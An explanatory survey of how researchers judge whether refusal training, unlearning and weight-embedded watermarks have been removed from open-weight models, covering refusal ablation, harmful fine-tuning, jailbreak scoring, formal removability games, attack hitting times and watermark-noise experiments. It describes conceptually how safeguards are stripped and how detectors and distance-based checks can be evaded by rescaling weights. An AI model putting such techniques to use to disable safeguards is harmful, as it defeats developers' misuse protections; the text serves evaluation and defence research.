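# Measuring capability loss when safeguards are removed from model weights

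## The models compared and the quantities measured

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in current models) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface, or can publish them for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most such releases leave out the training code and data.

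Developers cannot take back published weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model unobserved and modify its weights. Protections outside the model, such as a filter that screens requests and answers, are therefore of little use against a determined misuser. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe them as trivial to disable. Safeguards built into the weights are harder to remove, but people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

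If that is right, asking whether someone can remove a safeguard is not very informative, and it is better to ask what the removal requires and how much it damages the model. Removal takes time, data and computing power, and it may make the model worse at everything else. Researchers usually count a removal as a success only if the damage is small, but they do not all measure damage in the same way.

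### Safeguards in the weights, and how people change them

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard. The developer trains the model on examples until it declines harmful requests but still answers ordinary ones. The knowledge needed for a harmful answer mostly stays in the model.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that lets a detector recognise machine-made material. In text, it is usually a slight bias in the choice of words. It does not prevent harmful answers. Many watermarking schemes add the pattern as the model picks each word, and a user who runs the model privately can skip that step. The relevant watermarks for open-weight models are therefore those that developers write into the weights.

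Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, either by filtering the training data or by training the finished model to lose what it has learned, which researchers call unlearning. Removing this safeguard means restoring a skill that the model would still have if it had only been trained to refuse, so the two safeguards need different tests.

Fine-tuning and refusal ablation are two ways of changing weights that come up often. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen, usually small, dataset. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that even common, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken refusal. They also list fine-tuning and weight editing among the ways to strip content labels. Refusal ablation, or "abliteration", edits the weights to remove an internal direction linked to refusing,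 without further training. It goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. Later results in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) suggest that the direction reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless requests more than refusal in general.

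The version that the developer publishes, with the safeguard in place, is the released model. The version with changed weights is the modified model.

### Why capability enters the verdict

A model that complies with every request but can no longer reason gives little help to someone trying to misuse it. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) write in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that a model must be both willing and able to give a useful answer, and that an incoherent answer is as useless as a refusal. They were studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals without changing its weights. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

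They then tested whether jailbreaks make models worse. An ordinary chat model might answer a jailbroken prompt poorly because it is still partly refusing or because the jailbreak has reduced its ability. To separate these causes, they ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse. In a second experiment, they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in other tests tended to produce worse answers.

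Changes to weights can do the same, and more drastically. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the fine-tuning settings that made models score highest on harmful compliance. With no limit on capability loss, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, whose accuracy on a knowledge test had dropped from 59% to 18%, where guessing would score a little over 10%. A ranking by compliance alone would have put this version first.

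Hossain and colleagues call a model successfully tampered only if it complies more with unsafe prompts and largely keeps its general capabilities. They concede that keeping capabilities may not be a general requirement. Breaking into a website takes coding ability, so a modified model that has lost that ability is no use for it. Writing abusive messages takes much less capability, so a weakened model could still do it. A strict capability requirement therefore suits the study of skilled misuse but will probably understate the danger of misuse that takes little skill.

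### Four choices

Researchers have to settle four things to reach a verdict. Formally, these are a function, a model, a number and a pass-or-fail test.

Measuring capability loss requires a quality loss function, a rule that gives a number for how much worse the modified model is. Most often this number is a difference in accuracy on a standard test, and it depends heavily on which test is used. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo score about one percentage point apart on the exam-question test MMLU and nine points apart on a harder version of it. The same damage to a model could therefore look negligible on MMLU but serious on the harder test.

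A study also has to choose a reference model against which to measure the loss. The obvious choice is the released model, but a researcher may prefer the model from before the developer added the safeguard, because some safeguards themselves reduce capability. For example, *TamperBench* includes a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, using a method called TAR. Before any attack, this version scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended original scored about 45%. If a study allows a loss of one tenth of the reference score, a modified version has to score only about 16% when the reference is the defended model, but about 40% when it is the original.

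A third candidate for comparison is another model that anyone can already get. This comparison fits the idea of marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. A modified model may be almost as capable as its released version but weaker than another model that is free to download. In that case, removing the safeguards has given a misuser little new capability.

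The loss threshold is the largest quality loss at which a removal still counts. Hossain and colleagues set it at 10% for their main results and 20% for comparison. The theory of misuse does not imply either figure.

The last measurement is the safeguard test, which shows whether the safeguard is gone. For a watermark, the researcher checks whether the detector still finds the pattern. For removed knowledge, the researcher usually scores the model on questions about the removed subject and counts the knowledge as restored if the score is above a recovery threshold. For refusal, the crudest method is to search the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every answer without one as compliance. Souly and colleagues compared this method with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search overstated the success of jailbreaks by 0.48 on average, while their own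 scoring method was off by about 0.01.

There are no agreed settings for these comparisons and measurements. Casper and colleagues note that there are no standard procedures for testing models under tampering, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

### The tests that recur

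| Test | Content | Score from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Knowledge: exam questions in 57 subjects, four options each | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning: 12,032 harder questions in 14 fields, mostly with ten options | A little above 10% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic: school problems in words, with a number as the answer | Near 0% |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods: questions that invite a popular but wrong answer | Depends on the version |
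| WMDP | Hazard-related knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, four options each | 25% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful compliance: 313 forbidden requests, with each answer rated from 0 to 1 | Not applicable |

The first three are used mainly to measure capability. TruthfulQA is often reported with them, though its place there is doubtful. Arditi and colleagues compared models before and after refusal ablation. For the largest model in each of five families, the MMLU score changed by between +0.1 and −1.4 points, while TruthfulQA fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA's categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that refusal training covers, so the scores may have fallen because the safeguard was removed and not because the models lost ability. Averaging TruthfulQA into a capability score may therefore count the removal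 of the safeguard as capability loss.

WMDP is usually used to test the safeguard, while MMLU or a similar benchmark tests what else the model has lost. Its questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, since publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would defeat the purpose. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) write in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, but the subsets in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, add up to 3,668, so older and newer scores may not be based on the same questions.

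StrongREJECT supplies the harmfulness score in many studies of refusal. A judge model, which is a second language model with scoring instructions, reads each request and answer. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (1) or not (0), and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is on five-step scales, which the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

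A refusal thus scores 0 whatever else it contains. An answer that complies, with 0.75 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness, scores 0.625.

This number partly reflects capability, since an incoherent model is neither specific nor convincing. The wrecked version of Qwen3-8B is one reason a separate capability test is still needed. Another is that Souly and colleagues chose requests that moderately capable models can answer, and for which a person with internet access could write a good reply within an hour. A damaged model can do well on these requests and still be useless for anything harder. An answer can also be convincing without being correct.

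### Points, relative drops and chance

A fall from 50% to 45% is a loss of 5 percentage points, or a relative loss of 10%, because 5 is a tenth of 50. Papers use both measures, so an unlabeled "10% loss" could mean either.

An invented example shows how much such details matter. The reference model scores 60% on a capability test. Someone has made two modified models, A and B, from it.

| Model | Capability score | Loss in points | Relative drop | Harmfulness score |
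| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 60% | – | – | – |
| A | 57% | 3 | 5% | 0.60 |
| B | 53% | 7 | 11.7% | 0.85 |

If a modified model may lose at most 10% of the original model's score, it must score at least 54%. Only A then counts as a successful removal, and the highest harmfulness recorded for a successful removal is 0.60. Raising the limit to 20% for the same models lowers the minimum score to 48%, so B also counts and the highest harmfulness rises to 0.85.

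The other choices can also make B pass. If the limit is 10 percentage points, the minimum score is 50% and B passes. If the researcher keeps the 10% relative limit but uses another available model that scores 58% as the reference, B's drop is 8.6%, so B also passes.

The ordinary relative drop also understates the loss because it ignores chance. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses blindly still gets about 25%, so only the part of a score above 25% reflects ability. If the invented test is of this kind, the reference has 35 points above chance, and B has lost 7 of them, which is a 20% loss rather than the ordinary 11.7%. The distortion is smaller with ten options, because blind guessing then gets only about 10%. In MMLU-Pro, 83% of the questions have ten options, and the average is 9.47.

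A score can fall below chance if researchers mark answers that name no option as wrong, as Hossain and colleagues do. Wang and colleagues instead pick an option at random for such answers, which keeps a broken model near chance. Hossain and colleagues' defended Llama model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, often writing out the text of an option instead. When a judge model graded the same answers by their content, the score rose from 18% to 24%, so part of the apparent loss of knowledge was a failure to follow the answer format.

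Small differences near the limit also deserve suspicion because the test sample is small. Hossain and colleagues run MMLU-Pro on a sample of 560 questions to save computing time, so the one point that excludes B under the 10% limit amounts to five or six answers.

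## Formal definitions of a successful removal

Cryptographers define breaking a cipher as winning a game between an attacker and a defender, with exact rules for what each side sees and when the attacker wins. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn et al., 2024) defines removing a watermark from published weights in the same way. Its game fixes the quality loss function, the reference model, the loss threshold and the safeguard test. Replacing the watermark detector with a refusal test or a knowledge test gives a definition for other safeguards.

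### The removability game

A watermarking scheme consists of three algorithms. Setup produces a secret key. Watermark takes some original content $x$ and the key, and returns a marked version, $x_{\text{wat}}$. Detect takes any content and the key, and returns true or false. The content is a list of $n$ numbers, such as some of a model's weights.

1. A challenger, in the role of the developer, runs Setup and keeps the key.
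2. The challenger draws an original $x$ from a distribution of possible originals and computes $x_{\text{wat}}$.
3. The adversary receives $x_{\text{wat}}$ and produces a new version, $x'$.
4. The adversary wins if Detect finds no watermark in $x'$ and the quality loss is acceptable, meaning $L(x, x') \le \ell(n)$.

Here $x_{\text{wat}}$ is the released model, $x'$ the modified model, $L$ the quality loss function and $\ell(n)$ the loss threshold, which may depend on the size of the content. Any rule that takes two lists of numbers and returns one number qualifies as $L$, including a difference in accuracy on MMLU.

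The loss in step 4 is measured relative to $x$, the unmarked original, which the adversary never sees. If the watermark has already lowered the model's accuracy by 2 points and the threshold is 4 points, the adversary can lower it by only 2 more. The adversary cannot check either winning condition, because computing $L(x, x')$ requires $x$ and running Detect requires the key. Someone removing refusal training is in a much easier position, because they can see whether the model now complies and can compare its capability with that of the released model, which they have.

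Christ and colleagues call a watermark unremovable, for a given distribution, loss function and threshold, if every efficient adversary wins with at most negligible probability. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, a number that sets how hard the scheme should be to break. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that parameter. Experiments can show that a safeguard is removable by finding one efficient adversary that wins with more than negligible probability, but no number of failed attacks can establish that it is unremovable.

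A stricter limit on capability loss also makes a successful attack harder to demonstrate but a safeguard's robustness easier to prove. A developer proves more by showing that nobody can remove a safeguard even at a 20% loss than by showing this for a 10% loss, while an attack is more impressive if it causes the smaller loss.

The game has two loopholes that favor the developer. First, a detector that always returned true would make any watermark unremovable. Christ and colleagues therefore also require soundness, meaning that for any fixed content, the detector raises a false alarm with only negligible probability over the choice of key. Second, the game does not limit how much the watermark may damage the model. A developer could win by releasing pure noise, from which the adversary would learn nothing about $x$. This problem does not arise in their scheme, because the watermark changes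 the model only slightly, but it does arise for safeguards that greatly reduce capability.

### What the adversary must not know

An adversary who knows $x$ can submit it, because it has no watermark and its quality loss is zero. An adversary who can train a good model from scratch can ignore the released one and submit their own. No scheme can be unremovable against either adversary, so the definition is only useful with an assumption about what the adversary does not know.

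To pick each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives each of the $n$ tokens in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. In some models, the last layer adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's logit. In Christ and colleagues' watermarking scheme, the developer adds random noise to every bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The list of noise values, $\Delta$, is the secret key. Tokens with positive noise then appear a little more often in the model's text, so the watermark can be detected in the text as well as in the weights.

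The adversary, having seen the released biases, is assumed to treat the originals as normally distributed around them, with that same standard deviation $\varepsilon$ for each token. The adversary therefore knows roughly how far away the original is, but not in which direction.

This fails for many real models. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that most open models, including the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, have no output biases by default. An adversary who finds biases in such a model knows that the originals were zero, and can submit $x$ itself and win with no loss. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) objects that the biases favour the same tokens in every context, much like a fixed list of preferred words, and earlier work has shown that people can reconstruct such lists. Its own watermark changes the weights of the final layer so that the favoured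 tokens vary with the context. This watermark also requires the developer to keep the original weights private, so it cannot protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

Both objections show that the theorem covers a kind of adversary a developer may not face, but neither shows a mistake in the mathematics. The same question applies to refusal training whenever a developer publishes a version of the model from before that training, because an attacker then already has something close to $x$.

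### Theorem 1 and its size

For their main result about weights, Christ and colleagues take $L$ to be Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to $n$ dimensions:

$$L_2(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

Theorem 1 is that, under the assumption above, their watermark is unremovable at the threshold

$$\ell(n) = \frac{\varepsilon n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

The detector in this theorem subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's weights and takes the inner product of the difference with the key $\Delta$. For the unmodified released model, the difference is $\Delta$, so the score is $\Delta \cdot \Delta$, which is close to $\varepsilon^2 n$. The original model's score is 0. The detector returns true if the score is at least a fixed fraction of $\varepsilon^2 n$ and the suspect weights are not too far from the released ones.

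Let $u = x' - x_{\text{wat}}$ be the change that the adversary makes. The score of the modified version is then

$$(x' - x) \cdot \Delta = \|\Delta\|^2 + u \cdot \Delta$$

To remove the watermark, the adversary has to make the second term negative enough to cancel most of the first, which is about $\varepsilon^2 n$. The adversary does not know the direction of $\Delta$, so for any $u$ it picks, $u \cdot \Delta$ is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon \|u\|$. If $\|u\|$ is well below $\varepsilon n$, cancelling the first term would require a draw many standard deviations from the mean. The factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ in the threshold allows for the small chance of such a draw.

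The adversary starts at the released model and searches for the original without knowing which direction it lies in. The space has $n$ dimensions, where $n$ is in the tens of thousands, so almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the right one, and a step typically makes progress of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length. The adversary must therefore move very far from the released model before the detector stops responding. Since the released model is close to the original, the adversary also ends up far from the original, and the Euclidean loss is large.

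The watermark itself has a typical length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. The permitted loss is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{\varepsilon n / \sqrt{\log n}}{\varepsilon \sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{\log n}}$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and base-2 logarithms, $\log n$ is about 15.6 and the factor is about 57. By the theorem, an adversary who changes the biases by up to about 57 times as much as the developer did should still fail to remove the watermark.

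That number is only an illustration, because the theorem is asymptotic and gives no probability for $n = 50{,}000$. At a fixed size, even the choice of logarithm matters, since natural logarithms would give a factor of 68 instead of 57. If the detector requires half of the full score, a random change of the maximum permitted length would bring the score below that level about 2% of the time, which few people would call negligible. The detector's distance condition is also a problem. Christ and colleagues print its limit as $\varepsilon^2 n / 2$, which for this vocabulary is smaller than the permitted loss unless $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.51. With a weaker watermark, the adversary could leave the detector's range without exceeding the loss threshold. Both problems disappear as $n$ grows, but real vocabularies have a fixed size.

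With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the watermark moves a typical logit by about 0.5, while a change of the maximum permitted length moves it by about 28. Raising one token's logit by 28 relative to another multiplies the odds between them by more than a trillion, so a model with random changes of that size would write gibberish. The theorem therefore covers adversaries who are willing to wreck the model completely. If Euclidean distance were a good measure of damage, adversaries who want a working model would have to make smaller changes, and the theorem would cover them too.

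### Why distance between weights is not capability loss

It is not a good measure in general. The standard counterexample comes from attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token should draw on the others. For every token, the model computes a query vector using one set of weights and a key vector using another (these keys have nothing to do with the secret key of a watermark). The relevance of one token to another depends on the inner product of a query and a key. If someone multiplies all the query weights by a number $\alpha$ and divides all the key weights by it, the inner product stays the same:

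$$(\alpha q) \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha} k\right) = q \cdot k$$

Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that this rescaling leaves every output logit unchanged. It also works in models with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, and in models where several query heads share the same keys, if each group uses one scale. This covers most current open-weight designs.

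Multiplying the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves the model's answers and test accuracy unchanged, apart from rounding errors, but it moves the weights. If the query and key weights start out equally large, $\alpha = 8$ moves them by about five times their combined length. A large enough $\alpha$ moves them past any finite threshold on Euclidean distance, so a rule based on that distance would reject an intact model.

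Distance can also understate damage. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the key weights shrink to a thousandth of their former size. Setting them to zero is then a tiny change in distance, but it makes all the inner products zero, so the model can no longer tell which tokens are relevant to which. The rescaling itself covers a huge distance and does no damage, so distance is not a reliable measure of damage.

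Theorem 1 does not quite escape this problem, even though it concerns only the output biases. Adding the same constant to every bias changes no probability, because only differences between logits matter. In the example with 50,000 tokens, adding a constant of more than $57\varepsilon$ takes the adversary over the permitted loss without changing what the model writes. Elsewhere in their paper, Christ and colleagues argue that an adversary who raises all biases by a large amount might as well make a smaller change. For typical random changes to the biases, greater distance probably does mean worse text. But the theorem establishes only that an adversary who removes the watermark has moved the biases far. The further claim that the resulting model is bad depends on the choice of $L$.

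The obvious fix is to compare the models' outputs rather than their weights. Christ and colleagues do this themselves when they prove that a second detector, which sees only text, also still works after changes to the biases. In that proof, a modified model counts as high-quality at a given point in the text if the original model gives every token the modified model might plausibly produce at least $c_2$ times the probability that the modified model gives it. With $c_2 = 0.5$, for example, the modified model may at most double the probability of any such token. This also limits the KL divergence, a widely used measure of how far one model's next-word probabilities are from another's. If no probability more than doubles, the KL divergence of the modified model from the original is at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69 in natural units. Rescaling attention weights has no effect on either measure.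 In their experiments, Christ and colleagues use no distance measure and instead ask another language model to grade the text.

Differences in behaviour need more careful handling for refusal training, because the attacker is trying to change the behaviour. A modified model that answers harmful requests must differ from the released model on those requests, so KL divergence measured on them would count the removal of the safeguard as a loss of quality, much as TruthfulQA may do. KL divergence makes more sense on harmless requests, but a model can phrase its answers differently without being any less able. Accuracy on a capability test comes closer to measuring what misuse requires, but the result depends on the test.

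### Counting the steps of an attack

The removability game has a yes-or-no outcome. One can also ask how much work a removal takes. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), the central quantity is the number of training updates that an attacker needs. The attacker has a dataset, for instance of questions and answers on a subject that the developer removed, and fine-tunes the released model on it. A loss function gives a number for how badly the model does on that data (a training loss, which is different from the quality loss in the removability game). If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates and $s$ is the loss that the attacker is aiming for, the hitting time is

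$$T = \min\{t : \text{expected loss of } \theta_t \le s\}$$

If the attack never succeeds, $T$ is infinite. The expectation is over the attack's random elements, such as the order of the training examples.

For example, a model might have a single weight $a$ that starts at 0. The attacker wants it to be 1, so the loss is $(a-1)^2/2$, which starts at 0.5. Each update closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between $a$ and 1, and the attacker sets that share by choosing the step size. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, the loss falls below 0.05 after 11 updates. If each update closes the whole gap, this takes one update. The released model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the attacker's choice of step size.

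Rosati and colleagues therefore define hitting time for an attack whose target weights, training method and step sizes are all specified. A guarantee of tamper resistance is a lower bound on $T$ that holds for every attack in a stated family, including the fastest. Adding an attack to the family can lower this bound but never raise it. Readers can learn little from a claim such as "the safeguard survives 500 steps" without knowing which family of attacks it covers.

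Rosati and colleagues include capability only as an optional condition, noting that one can count only attacks that keep the loss of utility within a fixed tolerance. Utility here is what the model can do apart from the attacker's target. An attack that reaches the target but ruins the model for every other purpose is a success without the tolerance, but may have an infinite hitting time with it.

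Rescaling also affects hitting time. Multiplying query weights and dividing key weights by the same factor leaves a model's answers unchanged but alters how it responds to further training. Rosati and colleagues made six rescaled copies of Pythia-14M, a very small open-weight model, and trained them all on the same 128 random associations in the same order. The copies gave identical outputs at the start, yet they took between 865 and 1,825 updates to reach the same loss. They report the same kind of effect in models whose developers had filtered the training data. This is a weaker objection than the one to Euclidean distance, since the attacker really does need more updates for some copies than for others. But hitting time depends on how the weights are scaled, so an attacker who can easily rescale them does not have to train a slow copy.

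*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same people, shows how results become ambiguous without a clear rule about capability. It proposes a defence that alters the weights so that fine-tuning becomes unstable while the outputs stay the same. For each attack, it reports the average number of updates until the model either scores above 60% on the attacker's task or doubles in perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The paper counts a doubling as a collapse, and a collapse as a success for the defence. A small number of updates can therefore mean either that the model quickly learned the attacker's task or that it quickly collapsed.

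In one comparison the task was to make Llama-3.1-8B give harmful answers. This took 293 updates on average without the defence. With a mild version of the defence it took 33, and the final score averaged 67%, but perplexity doubled in at least one of the three runs. The spread between runs is 4.4 points. If that is a standard deviation, all three runs must have finished above 60%, including any whose perplexity doubled. Judged only by the attacker's target, the removal succeeded every time, in about a ninth of the updates needed without the defence. Under the perplexity rule, at least one of those same runs counts as a success for the defence. The researchers do not expect the mild version to protect anything, and with the most extreme version the average score fell below 5%. But the conflicting verdicts come from their success rule, and could arise with any defence tested this way.

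### Limits on the defender

The removability game puts its loss threshold on the modified model. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, put theirs on the released one. They study unlearning, and they ask whether a developer can remove one skill without harming others and without an attacker being able to bring it back. Let $\theta_0$ be the model before unlearning and $\theta$ the model after it. An edit meets their criterion if

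$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta; \theta_0) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a,\, f}\; M_f(\text{cast}(a(\theta))) \le \tau$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits collateral damage, the capability that the developer may sacrifice outside the target skill. It is unrelated to the noise in the watermark. In the second condition, $a$ is any attack within a given budget, $f$ is any format for the test questions, and $M_f$ is the attacked model's score on the target skill in that format. "Cast" converts the weights to the numerical precision in which people will run the model, because rounding can erase small changes. The second condition requires that even the best combination of attack and question format leaves the score at or below the cap $\tau$.

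Taking the maximum over formats makes this definition harder to satisfy than a single test. A model may be unable to name a fact when asked directly but still pick it out of a list. If any format reveals the skill, the developer has failed. Proud and Fram found no method that met all their requirements in trials with harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills.

In the trials on programming, where the skill to remove was Perl, Proud and Fram limited collateral damage by requiring that the share of solved problems fall by less than 0.10 in both Python and Bash. They also required that the average loss on general text rise by less than 0.05 nats, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity of about 5%. The work on convergence rates counts a doubling of perplexity as a collapse, which corresponds to a rise of 0.69 nats. Proud and Fram limit the damage that a developer may do to a model before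 release, while the perplexity rule limits the damage that an attacker may do afterwards, so the difference does not simply mean that one group is stricter.

Proud and Fram's criterion sets no limit on how much damage an attack does to the model. An attacked model that has regained Perl but can no longer write an English sentence still breaks the cap. This makes the criterion cautious from a safety point of view. Some modified models of little use may count as dangerous, but a safeguard cannot pass just because the attack damaged the model. In separate trials on refusal training, however, Proud and Fram counted an attacked model only if its output had not degenerated too far.

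Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, likewise require capability only of the model as released. This requirement closes the loophole described earlier, in which a developer could obtain excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. In their threat model, the developer seeks high scores on a capability test and a safety test at release, and a high safety score after the attack. For removed knowledge, the safety score is the share of hazard-related questions that the model gets wrong, and the attacker wants to lower it.

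Tamirisa and colleagues limit the attacker's computing power, giving 500 updates of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable budget. They exclude anyone willing to use a significant fraction of the computing power needed to train the model, since such a person could train an unprotected model instead. Christ and colleagues rule out the same person by assuming that the attacker has limited knowledge of good text. The two assumptions are not interchangeable, because an attacker with a published copy of the original weights violates the assumption about knowledge while using almost no computing power.

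Tamirisa and colleagues set no limit in their definition on capability loss for either the defender or the attacker. Their defended models scored 10.6 points lower on average than the undefended one on the parts of MMLU outside the restricted subject, which they describe as a trade-off. An attack that wrecks the model and leaves it guessing at the hazard-related questions counts as a success for the safeguard, just like an attack that leaves the model intact but fails.

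### One modified model, several verdicts

The same measurements can show that a removal meets one of these definitions and fails another, because the definitions place their limits on different models. In the following invented example, a developer removes a dangerous skill from a model, and someone then fine-tunes the released version for 400 updates to bring the skill back.

| Model | General capability | Dangerous skill |
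| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, before unlearning | 60% | 70% |
| Released | 58% | 30% |
| Modified | 53% | 62% |

Suppose the skill counts as restored above 60%, the attack first passes 60% at its last update, and every loss threshold for the attacker is a relative drop of 10%.

| Definition | What decides the case | Verdict on the removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removability game, loss counted from the original | 53% is below the minimum of 54% | Fails |
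| The same game, but with loss counted from the released model | 53% is above the minimum of 52.2% | Succeeds |
| Hitting time without a utility tolerance | The skill passes 60% | Succeeds after 400 updates |
| Hitting time with a tolerance, counted from the original | 53% is below the minimum of 54% | This run does not count |
| Proud and Fram's criterion, with $\varepsilon$ = 3 points and $\tau$ = 60% | Unlearning cost 2 points, but the attacked model exceeds the cap | Succeeds |
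| Tamirisa and colleagues' threat model, with a budget of 500 updates | The error rate on the skill falls from 70% to 38% within the budget | A strong attack, with no pass mark |

The table omits Euclidean distance because the attacker could exceed any distance threshold without changing the model's answers, by rescaling the attention weights after the last update. If the attack had taken 600 updates, it would have exceeded the example budget of Tamirisa and colleagues, but the result under both versions of the removability game would have stayed the same.

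Proud and Fram's criterion fits best for a developer who fears that an attacker needs only the dangerous skill, and the loss of 7 points of general capability should not reassure that developer. If the feared misuse also depends on general reasoning, the definition should include a loss threshold for the modified model. Whether the removal counts as successful then depends on whether that threshold is 54% or 52.2%, and the two differ only because the developer's own safeguard lowered general capability by 2 points.

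## Experiments on watermarks embedded in weights

A watermark is easier to test than refusal, because the developer has a detector for it. The detector gives each text a score, and the developer sets a cut-off that only a small share of unmarked texts exceed, usually 1%. The detection rate is the share of a model's texts that score above the cut-off. If someone has removed the watermark completely, the rate should drop to about 1%. Text quality is harder to measure, and researchers have done so in several ways.

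### Noise that ruins the text

Christ and colleagues tested their scheme, which adds noise of size $\varepsilon$ to the output biases, on two small models from Meta's OPT family. To imitate an adversary, they added further random noise to the same biases, at one, two and five times the size of the watermark. The larger model, with 6.7 billion weights, generated stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored each response out of 100, and text from the unmarked model averaged 59.9.

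When the added noise was as large as the watermark, the detection rate stayed above 80% for $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 or more. With twice the noise and $\varepsilon = 1$, quality fell to zero while the detection rate was still at least 50%. With five times the noise, quality was already close to zero at $\varepsilon = 0.6$.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss threshold in Theorem 1 is about 57 times the length of the watermark. That is eleven times the change that had already brought the judge's score close to zero, so the threshold is no use for deciding whether a model still works after its watermark is removed.

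The low detection rates under heavy noise are also misleading. The text detector adds up the secret noise values of the tokens in a response, counting each distinct token once, so it has very little to add up when a model keeps repeating a few words. With five times the noise, most responses had fewer than 20 distinct tokens, and detection failed.

However, the watermark was still in the weights. The weight-based detector uses the inner product described in the previous section, and random noise five times the watermark's size would typically change that score by only about 2% ($5/\sqrt{50{,}000}$). Detection from text failed because the text was too poor to test.

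Christ and colleagues also leave it unclear whether their results include repetitive responses. They write that their plots cover only responses with at least 20 distinct tokens, but they also attribute the failed detections to responses with fewer. If the plots exclude those responses, the detection rate under heavy noise describes only the minority of texts that were still varied.

### Perplexity as a quality measure

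Later experiments on watermarks mostly use perplexity instead of a judge's score. The watermarked model writes a text, and a larger model without the watermark computes how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the larger model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. More fluent text usually has lower perplexity.

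Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that repetitive text also gets a low perplexity, so they report the share of repeated three-token sequences as well. In a comparison in *MarkTune* by Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), text watermarked during sampling by one method had a perplexity of 4.89, slightly better than the 4.92 of unmarked text. But 18% of its three-token sequences were repeats, compared with 4% in the unmarked text. Perplexity might well have made the ruined OPT models look better than they were, too.

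Perplexity also depends on the sampling settings and the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues ran one watermarked model at three temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, and got perplexities of 3.91, 5.04 and 12.36. At a fixed temperature, the same model scored 6.50 on texts of 50 tokens and 3.75 on texts of 500. A loss threshold for perplexity therefore means little unless the modified model and the reference model generate texts of the same length with the same sampling settings.

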